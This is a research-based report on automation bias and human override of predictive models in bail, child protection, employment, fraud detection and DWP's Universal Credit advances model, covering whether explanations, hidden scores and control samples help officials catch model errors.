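Kentucky made risk scores a compulsory part of bail hearings in 2011. A study by Stevenson, cited by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, found that judges were more likely to override a low score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white defendant. Judges released more people immediately after the reform, but most of the increase disappeared within a few years. Another study, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, attributes part of a growing racial gap in detention to judges in whiter counties following the scores more closely. A score that treats two groups alike can therefore still widen the gap between them if officials follow it more often for one group.

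### Fair and discriminatory advice

The largest of these experiments took place outside government. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and a Spanish university, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people, and their pay depended on how one of their choices had performed.

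About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

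The professionals followed the two models equally often, but neither very often. Even when a model rated one candidate much higher than the other, they chose that candidate only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always taking the advice, but they earned no more than those who worked without AI. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion.

Yet the advice changed who was chosen. Professionals without AI favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model. The fair model didn't remove the preference for Germans. People who often disagree with a model can therefore still be influenced by it. If discriminatory advice changes the choice in only five pairs out of 100, an organisation that makes 10,000 such choices will make 500 of them differently.

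In the study by Gaudeul and colleagues, participants' stated preferences influenced their choices equally strongly with either model and without one. The models therefore neither suppressed people's biases nor made people freer to act on them. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that people override fair advice to suit their own preferences.

### Wrong scores on a child protection hotline

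An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let De-Arteaga and colleagues study what officials do when a child may be in danger, which experiments with invented cases can't show. Since August 2016, staff who answer calls about possible abuse or neglect have seen a score from 1 to 20 for most cases. A model estimates how likely each child is to be removed from home and how likely each is to be reported again, and the screen shows the highest score for any child in the case. If the removal score is 18 or more, a call worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against sending an investigator.

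For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros in place of real information from the records, so some displayed scores were wrong. Most displayed scores were the same as the correct score or close to it, but some were on the wrong side of the threshold for supervisor approval. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the call workers had seen and what the workers had done.

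The call workers' decisions changed noticeably after the tool arrived, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score that was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records. A low score probably looked odd to a worker who could see a long history of reports that the tool had counted as zero.

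In this study, "wrong" means only that the program miscalculated the score, not that the model misjudged the child. A model can underestimate the danger even when its records are accurate, and a call worker who reads the same records may have no reason to be suspicious. The Allegheny results are good evidence that people can catch a data fault when they have the correct data in front of them, but much weaker evidence that they would catch a biased model.

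People may also catch errors in one direction more than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts, where officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and to discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

Child protection workers, by contrast, seem to rarely defer to decision tools. The Living Library's *From satisficing to artificing* summarises Thea Snow's interviews with 13 people, only one of whom she classed as deferring. Most combined the tool with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing", and the next most common response was to ignore it. The one who deferred would investigate a child with five risk flags even if her own contact with the child had given no cause for concern. Snow suspected that this was caution more than trust in the tool, because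 she found nobody who would drop a case against their own judgement just because the score was low.

Snow also described a boy whom the tool rated as low risk, and added that the week before, staff had closed an almost identical case in which the child was being abused. Several practitioners said they would be more cautious with the new case. Snow thinks they gave one vivid memory too much weight, although a recent miss is also a reason to trust the tool a little less. The interviews can't show how common deference to the tool is, since people may not notice or admit that a score has swayed them.

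### A tool that helped without closer agreement

The strongest evidence that officials can make good use of a score comes from a randomised trial in another American child protection agency. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports on 4,681 cases. Teams of about five social workers could look up a score for a random selection of reported families, and worked as before on the others. The score showed the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. Looking it up was voluntary, and teams did so in at least 73% of decisions.

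Children in the group with the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other group, although teams investigated about the same share of families in both. Teams with the score investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy, partly by using information that the score left out. The reduction didn't come from investigating more of the children with high scores, so an agency that measured only how often its staff followed the score might have concluded that the tool was useless.

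Notes from the team meetings suggest that the score helped by summarising the family's history with the agency, which a team member would otherwise have had to piece together from old records in the few minutes available. With the score, teams seem to have talked more about matters the model did not cover, such as who lived in the home and what had changed recently. The score helped mainly in complicated cases, including those where the team had said it was unsure.

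The score may also have corrected a bias in the teams' own decisions. Without it, they investigated low-scoring Black children much more often than other low-scoring children, but the rates were similar when they had the score. But only 4% of the children were Black, so Grimon and Mills advise caution about this result. Differences in harm by ethnicity, gender and income also roughly halved, though these changes were not statistically significant.

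Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This is less certain than the main result, because they had to estimate the results of an algorithm-only group, which would have been unlawful and impractical to run. The main result comes from one county, and serious injuries are rare, so the true reduction could be quite a bit smaller or larger than 21%. A trial of a similar tool in another agency found slightly shorter team discussions, but the pandemic disrupted the trial and it could not detect effects on the children.

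### Swedish caseworkers and the unemployed

The Swedish employment service uses an algorithm to predict whether an unemployed person will find work within six months without help. It recommends either independent job search or a support programme such as coaching or training. The caseworker sees the recommendation but not the score behind it, talks to the jobseeker and makes the decision. Rambjer's 2025 working paper, *Prediction versus Discretion*, analyses 130,705 of these decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. Jobseekers book a time rather than a particular caseworker, so whom they meet is largely chance and the caseworkers' results can be compared.

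Caseworkers departed from the algorithm's recommendation in 13.5% of cases. The rate was 9.3% when it recommended independent search and 53.7% when it recommended a programme. Because about 91% of the recommendations were for independent search, assigning everyone to independent search would have matched the algorithm more often than the caseworkers did (about 91% of cases, compared with 86.5%).

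Rambjer tested whether the departures helped by measuring how many of the people whom caseworkers left to search alone found full-time work within six months. If a caseworker and the algorithm each leave the same share of people without a programme, the better predictor is the one whose group has the higher share finding work. The caseworkers' figure was 1.3 percentage points lower than the estimate for the algorithm. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm, although 71% did better than they would have done by choosing at random. The algorithm itself was not very accurate. The employment service reported that it classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification.

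A caseworker could be worse than the algorithm at predicting who will struggle to find work and still make better use of the programmes. Someone with poor prospects may gain nothing from a course, while someone with better prospects may need only a little coaching. Rambjer found no sign in the overall results that caseworkers made better use of the programmes. She estimates that departing from the algorithm to the average extent reduced full-time employment within six months by about 1.4 percentage points. After a year, the difference was no longer statistically significant. These figures would not include benefits that take longer to appear.

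When caseworkers turned down a recommendation for job search assistance, they had to give a reason. The results varied a great deal between reasons, compared with the 56% that Rambjer estimates for jobseekers in general:

| Reason for choosing independent search instead | Jobseekers | Found full-time work |
|---|---|---|
| Already has some work or will start a job soon | 1,164 | 79% |
| Caseworker thinks they will find work | 502 | 62% |
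| Already has help from a scheme run by employers and unions | 295 | 39% |
| On the board of a company | 448 | 38% |
| Declined the programme | 195 | 24% |

Departures from the algorithm turned out best when the person had found a job, a fact the algorithm did not have. Those based on the caseworkers' own predictions also did fairly well. But fewer than a quarter of the people who simply didn't want the programme found full-time work. The algorithm had correctly classed many of them as at risk, although this doesn't prove that the programme would have helped. Some of the other departures may not have been disagreements, since the service's guidelines treat board membership or help from elsewhere as reasons not to offer a programme.

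Caseworkers also changed who received help. The algorithm recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden. Rambjer thinks this gap was wider than the two groups' job prospects justified. Caseworkers assigned 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of Swedish-born people to programmes, narrowing the gap mainly by sending more of the Swedish-born. Within the first year, these departures from the recommendations lowered employment among the Swedish-born and did not change it among immigrants.

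Experience doesn't seem to explain which caseworkers beat the algorithm. Those who did had about the same pay and length of service as the others, and they departed from its recommendations less often.

### When hardly anyone overrides

Some agencies report that staff depart from predictions far less often. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the profile but reportedly did so in fewer than one case in 100. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner or former partner will be attacked again. Officers reportedly kept its automatic rating about 95% of the time.

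The Spanish figure can't prove that officers rubber-stamp the ratings, although critics often cite such figures as proof. If the ratings were right 95% of the time, officers who corrected every error and changed nothing else would also keep 95% of them. So would officers who changed one rating in 20 at random. It also matters whether officers raised or lowered the ratings, because an underestimate could lead to a woman's death.

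The Polish figure is more informative because it limits how many errors staff can have corrected. If they changed fewer than 1% of profiles, most of the program's errors must have gone uncorrected, unless it was almost perfect, which is unlikely for predictions about finding work. We can't tell from the figure why staff changed so few. They may have trusted the program, had no time to question it, or expected trouble from a manager if they did.

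### When an override is worth making

An official's skill alone does not justify overruling a model. Suppose a model is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases and an official in 80%, and they make their mistakes independently. They will disagree in 26 cases out of 100, and the model will be right in 18 of those. If the official always follows her own judgement, accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. She can improve on the model only if she can recognise some of the eight cases where she is right and it is wrong.

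The best sign that an official is right to overrule a prediction is a specific fact that the model lacks, such as a signed employment contract or what a caller has just reported about a child. A general feeling that the score looks a bit high is a much worse sign. Similarly, when company planners adjusted sales forecasts, their large changes tended to help, while their small ones often did harm. Experts may also know more than the model does, as Senegal's tax inspectors apparently did.

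The child protection trial and the Swedish study made different comparisons, so their results can both be right even though they seem to point in opposite directions. Grimon and Mills compared people who had a score with people who did not, which is the comparison an agency needs when deciding whether to introduce a model. Rambjer compared people who had a recommendation with an algorithm acting alone, which is what an agency needs to know about when deciding how much freedom to give its staff. A tool can improve officials' decisions even if they still decide less well than the tool would alone, so the Swedish results don't show that caseworkers would do better without the algorithm.

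In other comparisons, officials have also done worse than an algorithm acting alone. Rambjer cites a study of American bail hearings in which judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendations made less accurate predictions on average. In Boston, researchers' rankings of restaurants by risk of hygiene violations predicted violations considerably better than inspectors did. The inspectors often departed from the rankings, partly to meet other goals of their department, but this did not improve the results. Tools also have little effect when officials ignore them. In a Swiss trial, some employment caseworkers received a statistical tool for choosing programmes, but they followed it so seldom that it made no significant difference to employment.

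Some overrides that look like mistakes are sensible because one error is much worse than the other. If missing a child in danger is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, a call worker should overrule a low score whenever the chance of danger is above one in 21. Investigators will find nothing wrong on most of the resulting visits, so a simple count of errors will make the call worker look worse than the model. This reasoning has a limit, because an agency with a fixed number of investigators has to skip one family to visit another.

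Trust matters too, but distrusting a model more doesn't necessarily make officials better at spotting its errors. Suppose an official reads about a scandal and begins to reject 20% of the model's outputs at random. In the example of 900 right outputs and 100 wrong ones, he corrects 20 errors and introduces 180. The Dutch civil servants' reluctance to follow an algorithm may have been healthy, but the experiment couldn't show whether they had become better at recognising a wrong score.

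Workload may matter most, but none of the experiments and field studies described here varied how much time officials had for each case. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research, largely from outside government, in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance, while having to answer for one's decisions reduced it. The child protection teams had only minutes per case, but they had about five people to look up records and argue about them, and the score reduced racial and other disparities more in larger teams. A benefits official who works alone through a queue of flagged claims may have neither the information nor the colleagues that made the score useful.

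## Whether explanations reduce over-reliance

Most agencies could show the reasons for a score on the screen, though few could give every caseworker a team of colleagues to debate cases with. Agencies that show the reasons hope that officials will notice the bad ones. For example, if the screen shows that the model flagged a claim because the claimant has no registered address, a caseworker with the tenancy agreement in front of her will realise that the flag is wrong.

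But reasons may also make any score more convincing, right or wrong, or busy officials may not read them. To find out which happens, researchers can show some people a model's output alone and others the same output with an explanation, and count how many right and wrong outputs each group accepts. The three possibilities predict different results:

| If officials... | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted |
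|---|---|---|
| notice bad reasons | As many or more | Fewer |
| find any reasons persuasive | More | More |
| don't read the reasons | No change | No change |

### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people in four online experiments to estimate the prices of flats with a model's help. Some saw only the model's prediction. Others also saw its whole formula, which in the simplest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Both groups saw the same predictions.

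People who saw the simplest formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely on ordinary flats, where doing so would have helped them. In three of the four experiments, people who saw a formula were also worse at correcting a large mistake. The model priced an invented one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms far too high because the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000. People could have worked this out from the formula, but those who saw it stayed closer to the model's price than those who didn't.

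The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the flat itself. The difference disappeared in the experiment where people estimated every price before they saw the model. It also largely disappeared when an on-screen message warned that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning led people to give estimates further from the model's price.

The participants were members of the public paid a flat fee of at most $2.50, regardless of their accuracy. Professionals might look more carefully, but they also have more cases to get through.

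### Reasons that persuade

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that nobody could do very well just by copying it. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and its confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the words in a review that most influenced the answer.

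People judged 82% of the beer reviews correctly on their own, and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% with them. Explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the tasks. With explanations, people tended to do better when the AI was right, but they did worse on the beer reviews and the law questions when it was wrong.

Overall accuracy can hide an increase in over-reliance. The AI was right about 42 of 50 beer reviews and wrong about 8. If an explanation leads someone to accept one more of the right answers and one more of the wrong ones, their accuracy stays the same, but they now accept an extra eighth of the AI's mistakes.

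The exception was book reviews, where explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy. Bansal and colleagues think participants may have noticed these obvious mistakes and become more wary.

For the law questions, the researchers found no program that could write reasonable explanations, so they took explanations from a preparation book and wrote their own argument for each of the other answers. A language model can now produce such arguments for almost any conclusion. An agency that wants a language model to explain its fraud flags should therefore worry about how convincing the text will be when a flag is wrong.

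A small persuasive effect would also do more harm in fraud work than it did in this experiment. The AI judged 84% of the reviews correctly, but in the earlier example of 10,000 benefit claims, only 180 of the 665 flags were right. If an explanation makes caseworkers five percentage points more likely to refuse any flagged claim, they will refuse 9 more wrong claims and 24 more correct ones.

Many earlier experiments had found that explanations helped, but they usually involved an AI that was much better at the task than the participants. In one that Bansal and colleagues cite, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI that gave explanations, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When an AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they can't tell when it is wrong.

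*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations, which is like falling from the 50th percentile to about the 41st. The combination outperformed people alone when they were better at the task than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

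That average doesn't show what explanations add. But if people improve on an AI mainly when they have information it lacks, a list of the model's reasons won't give them that information.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking an output against what they would gain by getting the answer right. In a simple version of this idea, an official checks an output when

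p × q × B > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, q is the chance that a check would reveal the error, B is how much the official values catching it, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose a caseworker thinks one flag in four is wrong, expects to spot the error in 80% of checks, and considers a caught error worth an hour of her time. A check is then worth up to 0.25 × 0.8 × 60 = 12 minutes. If it takes 20 minutes, she will accept the flag without checking. If she can see from an explanation which record to look at, and the check then takes only five minutes, she will do it.

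Telling the caseworker how often flags are wrong might also reduce over-reliance, without explaining individual cases. If she knew that nearly three in four flags were wrong, as in the example of 10,000 claims, then by the formula a check would be worth up to 35 minutes of her time, so she would do the 20-minute check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers about equally often with and without explanations. In harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance, because checking the AI's answer took much less effort than solving the maze. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to understand. People also accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when they were paid more for correct answers.

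Many other experiments may have found no benefit from explanations because checking them saved people little effort. In a reading test, for example, checking the AI's explanation can take about as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question, so people have little reason to check.

Mazes are an unusually favourable case because anyone can follow a route and see whether it reaches the exit. A caseworker can confirm that a claimant's bank account is new and still not know whether the claim is wrong. If her employer penalises wrong payments but not wrong refusals, as American states now have some reason to do with food assistance, she gains little from identifying a false flag (B is small), and even a quick check may not seem worthwhile.

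### Fraud analysts

The studies closest to government fraud work took place at a large online retailer, which uses a model to score each payment for fraud. The system approves low-risk payments automatically and rejects the riskiest. Human analysts review most of the payments in between, where the model is least certain.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three professional analysts decide on real past payments whose outcomes were known. The analysts saw only the transaction details for some payments, the details and the model's score for others, and the details, the score and an explanation for the rest. The explanations listed the six features that contributed most to the score, according to LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a similar method for models made of decision trees.

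The score made the analysts faster but less accurate. With explanations, they regained most of the lost accuracy, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study with the same three analysts and a more realistic design. The share of fraudulent payments was the real rate of 15%, down from half in the original study. Analysts could now pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Each condition had 500 payments, up from 200 or 300. The new study also added two kinds of sham explanation, one listing randomly chosen features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the customer's internet address.

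| Analysts saw | Accuracy, original study | Accuracy, new study | Seconds per payment, new study | Revenue lost, new study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction details only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 51 | 8.9% |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 58 | 11.6% |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 67 | 9.7% |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 66 | 10.0% |
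| Details, score and random features | – | 82.7% | 56 | 9.0% |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 62 | 9.7% |

This time the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. The explanations did not significantly improve any measure of correct decisions, and they slowed the analysts down. The analysts did about as well with sham explanations as with real ones.

The times include ten minutes for every payment an analyst passed to a senior colleague. Analysts passed on 2.2% of payments with the score and 5.9% without it, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment.

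### Why the realistic design changed the result

The share of fraud in the sample has a large effect on accuracy. In the new study, analysts who saw the score caught 49% of the frauds and wrongly blocked 12% of the honest payments. When 15% of payments are fraudulent, their accuracy is 82%. With the same error rates on a sample that was half fraud, it would have been 69%.

The mix can also change which condition comes out ahead. With LIME, analysts caught only 39% of the frauds but wrongly blocked just 8% of the honest payments. At the real fraud rate, they were slightly more accurate than with the score alone. On a half-fraud sample, the same error rates would have made them less accurate, at about 65%. (These differences could all be chance, since 500 payments contain only about 75 frauds.)

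Analysts also bring expectations from their normal work. Someone who usually finds fraud in about one payment in seven may approve too many in an experiment where half the payments are fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues think this may have lowered accuracy in the original study.

The new study also measured the money lost through mistakes. The researchers estimated that approving a fraudulent payment of $100 costs the retailer $300, including penalties from card companies and the further fraud it attracts. Blocking an honest payment of $100 costs about $80, because many customers pay another way and most come back. An honest sale is worth $400, including the customer's future purchases.

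An analyst who approved every payment would be right about 85% of the time, more often than in any condition in the table. But this would lose the retailer about 13% of its possible revenue if all payments were the same size, a larger loss than in any condition. LIME had the highest accuracy of the seven conditions and also the highest losses. A benefits agency would need to weigh errors differently, because a family that loses its rent money can't fix the problem by trying another card, as a shopper whose payment is declined can.

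The reversal is smaller than it first appears, because neither study found good evidence that explanations improved the analysts' decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the original gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not.

### Confidence without better decisions

The analysts said they were sure of more of their decisions when they had explanations: 24% with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. Losses were also largest with LIME, which an agency might have chosen if it had tested explanations by asking its staff whether they found them helpful.

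The analysts could tell that something was wrong with the sham explanations. They rated the information on the screen much lower and felt less sure of their decisions. Yet their decisions were about as good as with the real explanations, and they didn't ask for help significantly more often. In an interview, one analyst reported working faster by no longer using explanations that didn't make sense.

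The study had only three analysts, which leaves some doubt about the results. Practice may also have affected the results, because the analysts went through the conditions in order, with the sham explanations last. They had less feedback than in their normal work, where managers show them examples of their mistakes. With such feedback, they might learn to use explanations better.

The studies also don't measure over-reliance directly. The model's predictions were uncertain for all the payments, and the analysts saw a score instead of a recommendation to approve or reject. The studies do show that explanations gave experienced analysts little help in telling fraudulent payments from legitimate ones in real cases.

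The retailer had only three suitable analysts, and many agencies would struggle to run a larger trial. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested whether language models could stand in for people in such experiments. They ran 14 models through versions of five earlier studies and compared how people and models ranked the explanations. In a study of which explanations best help health professionals improve a model, 12 of the 14 tended to agree with the human ranking, but the agreement was statistically clear for only five. The researchers recommend the method as a supplement to tests with people. It could help an agency discard a poor explanation early, but language models may not behave like caseworkers who are tired and have a queue of cases to clear.

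### Factory workers and radiologists

Explanations clearly helped experts in two experiments reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In one, workers at a Siemens factory each checked 200 images of electronic products for defects. All saw a picture of a faultless product for comparison and a quality score from an AI. Some also saw a heatmap, which used colour to mark where the AI located the possible defect. In the other, 113 American radiologists each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. They too saw either an AI score alone or a score with a heatmap, but they had no reference picture.

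The heatmaps raised the factory workers' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% and the radiologists' from 79.1% to 83.8%, averaging each person's accuracy on images with and without a problem. Neither group took longer. But only the factory workers became better at rejecting the AI's mistakes:

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: right predictions accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% |
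| Factory workers: wrong predictions accepted | 13.6% | 3.1% |
| Radiologists: right predictions accepted | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists: wrong predictions accepted | 42.3% | 49.2% |

With explanations, the radiologists accepted more of the AI's predictions, both right and wrong, as we would expect if the explanations were persuading them. The increase for wrong predictions may be partly due to chance. The radiologists still did better overall because the AI was usually right and they had been rejecting more than a quarter of its correct predictions, so the explanations mainly reduced their under-reliance.

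The task probably explains the difference. When a heatmap marks a spot on a circuit board, the worker can compare it with the same spot on the picture of a faultless board and see whether the AI has mistaken a speck of dust for a fault. A heatmap on an X-ray saves the radiologist some searching, but it doesn't make it easier to decide whether a faint shadow is a lesion, which is the difficult part of the job.

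### What the reader can check

The retailer's fraud analysts asked for something similar to what the factory workers had. They wanted reasons they could easily check against other parts of the data, and information on how accurate such explanations had been on earlier payments. An explanation is most likely to expose a mistake when it quickly leads the reader to evidence the model lacked or misread. If readers can only judge whether the reason sounds sensible, they will accept a wrong output that comes with a plausible reason.

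Of the 665 claims the model flagged, 485 were correct, so this matters a lot for benefits. The model may have flagged some of these claimants because of a faulty record. A reason that names the record would help a caseworker find the mistake, much as access to the correct records seems to have helped the call workers in Allegheny County. Other claimants really have just moved and opened a new account, so a caseworker who checks those facts will only confirm them, even though the claims are correct.

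Suppose caseworkers notice half of the faulty records without an explanation and 90% with one, and clear the claimant whenever they do. Suppose also that the explanation makes them five percentage points more likely to refuse the honest claimants whose records are accurate. The overall effect on honest claimants then depends on how many of the false flags come from faulty records:

| False flags caused by faulty records | More people cleared | More people wrongly refused |
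|---|---|---|
| 5% (24 people) | 10 | 23 |
| 20% (97 people) | 39 | 19 |

The two effects cancel out when about 11% of false flags come from faulty records. An agency could estimate its own share by checking the records behind a sample of false flags. If the share is low, it should get caseworkers better evidence, such as tenancy agreements, before it works on explaining scores.

The wording can also make a reason easier to check, by including where a fact came from and whether anyone has verified it. A caseworker who reads "Account opened on 3 May, according to the application form; not yet checked with the bank" knows she can confirm the date with the bank. "New bank account: 10 points" doesn't include either detail. If the agency's records show that most claims flagged for this reason turn out to be correct, it could add that too.

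A hospital manager can check some parts of a demand forecast in the same way. Suppose the forecast of 120 admissions for next Tuesday starts from a current level of 110 a day, but her wards have been admitting 125. She finds that the daily data feed has left out one unit since Friday. Because the breakdown includes the starting level, she can see that it is 15 too low and raise the forecast to 135.

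A breakdown of the forecast won't show the person using it what the model has left out. If a nearby walk-in centre closes on Monday, the breakdown won't include the closure, and a tidy list of weekday, holiday and weather effects may distract them from it, much as the formula seems to have distracted people from the flat with three bathrooms. A warning might help more than a longer breakdown. For example, the tool could warn them that Tuesday will be hotter than any day in the model's training data.

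## Arrangements that keep the human decision independent

Explanations and warnings give an official more to read alongside the model's output. An agency can also change when she sees the output, or not show it to her at all, so that she has to judge the evidence herself.

### Hiding the score

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used to make every claimant attend an appointment, where staff checked their circumstances before paying a Universal Credit advance. After it let people apply online, it received around 100,000 suspected fraudulent requests in 18 months, worth £98 million to £147 million. Trendall reports that DWP introduced the advances model in 2021 as one of several controls against this fraud.

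Before DWP pays any high-risk request, an employee reviews it without seeing a risk rating or knowing that the model referred it. She also receives control cases, a random sample of requests that the model rated as low risk.

An employee who doesn't know the model's score can't defer to it. But if the model flagged nearly every case in her queue, she can guess that it flagged the one in front of her. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, 27% of the flagged claims and 1.3% of the others are wrong. If unflagged controls make up 5% of her queue, a case has a 26% chance of being wrong, so its presence in the queue is almost as strong a sign of error as a visible flag. If controls make up half the queue, the chance is 14%.

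Hiding the flag this well means adding 665 controls to the 665 flagged claims, which doubles the work and delays about 656 honest claimants. Even perfect reviewers would find only about 9 more wrong claims. DWP does not disclose how many controls it uses.

Controls are also the only direct way to find out what the model misses. If staff reviewed 2,000 unflagged claims and found 26 wrong ones, the agency could estimate that the model misses between 75 and 170 wrong claims in every 10,000. A few hundred controls would give a much wider range.

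DWP's published documents on the model don't compare decisions by staff who see the score with decisions by staff who don't, so the benefit of hiding the score is plausible but unmeasured. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis from February 2024 didn't mention automation bias. The magazine asked DWP whether it had studied automation bias but had received no reply by the time of publication.

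### What "2.9 times" can mean

The Department for Work and Pensions reports that staff refuse flagged requests 2.9 times as often as requests in a comparison sample. Hiding the model's score from staff makes this figure more credible, because staff who knew which requests were flagged might refuse them for that reason alone. If staff don't know and refuse requests at random, the ratio will be close to 1.

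The comparison sample is harder to understand. DWP describes it as a random sample of low-risk requests combined "in equal proportions" with a random sample of high-risk ones, which sounds like half and half. But suppose staff refuse 20% of the high-risk requests and none of the low-risk ones. They would refuse 10% of a half-and-half sample, and the model would be exactly twice as effective. Any refusals among the low-risk requests would push the ratio below 2. With p for the share of high-risk requests that staff refuse and r for the share of low-risk ones:

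ratio = p / [(p + r) / 2] = 2p / (p + r) ≤ 2

DWP can't have got 2.9 from a plain half-and-half sample unless the sample was so small that chance distorted it. It may have weighted the two halves to match their real shares of all requests. Or "equal proportions" may mean it took the same fraction of each group, for example 1% of the high-risk requests and 1% of the low-risk ones. Either way, the comparison is with requests in general.

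If so, the share of refusable requests that the model finds is 2.9 times the share of all requests that it flags. A model that flags 5% of requests would find 14.5% of those that staff would refuse if they reviewed every request, and miss the rest. DWP does not disclose what share its model flags.

DWP estimates that fraud and error in advances came to between zero and £60 million in 2024–25, at most 7.5% of the £0.8 billion it paid. If a similar share of requests were fraudulent, staff would refuse at most about 22% of flagged requests, and nearly four in five people flagged would be honest.

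That estimate is uncertain partly because DWP doesn't measure fraud in advances directly. Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, told members of Parliament in a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that DWP had no formal programme of random checks on advances and inferred the level of fraud from its wider statistics. A properly weighted control sample should give at least a rough measure, but perhaps the sample is too small or the reviews are too quick to be reliable.

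### Whom the model refers

DWP compared how often the model referred people in different groups in 2024–25 and how often staff then refused the payment. Each figure is relative to the largest group in its category: people aged 35 to 44, UK nationals, single claimants, or people who reported no illness.

| Group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that staff refused a referred request |
|---|---|---|
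| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 or over | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but staff refused a much smaller share of the older group's referred requests. For example, if staff refused 20% of the referred requests from the younger group, they refused about 12% of those from the older group. DWP accepts that the model isn't working as well as it expected for older claimants. The figure of 49 for the over-65s is less alarming than it looks, because this group made only 0.1% of the requests and includes only people in unusual circumstances, such as those who qualify through a younger partner.

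Staff refused almost the same share of referred requests from non-UK nationals as from UK nationals, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. But the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often, so honest non-UK nationals were also more than twice as likely to have a request delayed. Amsterdam's original model also flagged honest non-Dutch applicants much more often than honest Dutch ones, even though its flags were at least as reliable for non-Dutch applicants.

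DWP treats a group's results as good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below it, which is a weak test. Couples pass because the model referred them slightly less often than single people and staff refused them less often. But if staff refused 20% of the referred requests from single people, they refused only about 5% of those from couples, so about 95% of referred couples got their advance after a needless check. By this measure, the model's flags were worse for couples than for people aged 55 to 65, whose results DWP does consider a problem.

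The department also argues that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a fraudulent request may look like an honest one from a particular group. That could explain some of the disparities, though it doesn't help the honest people in that group.

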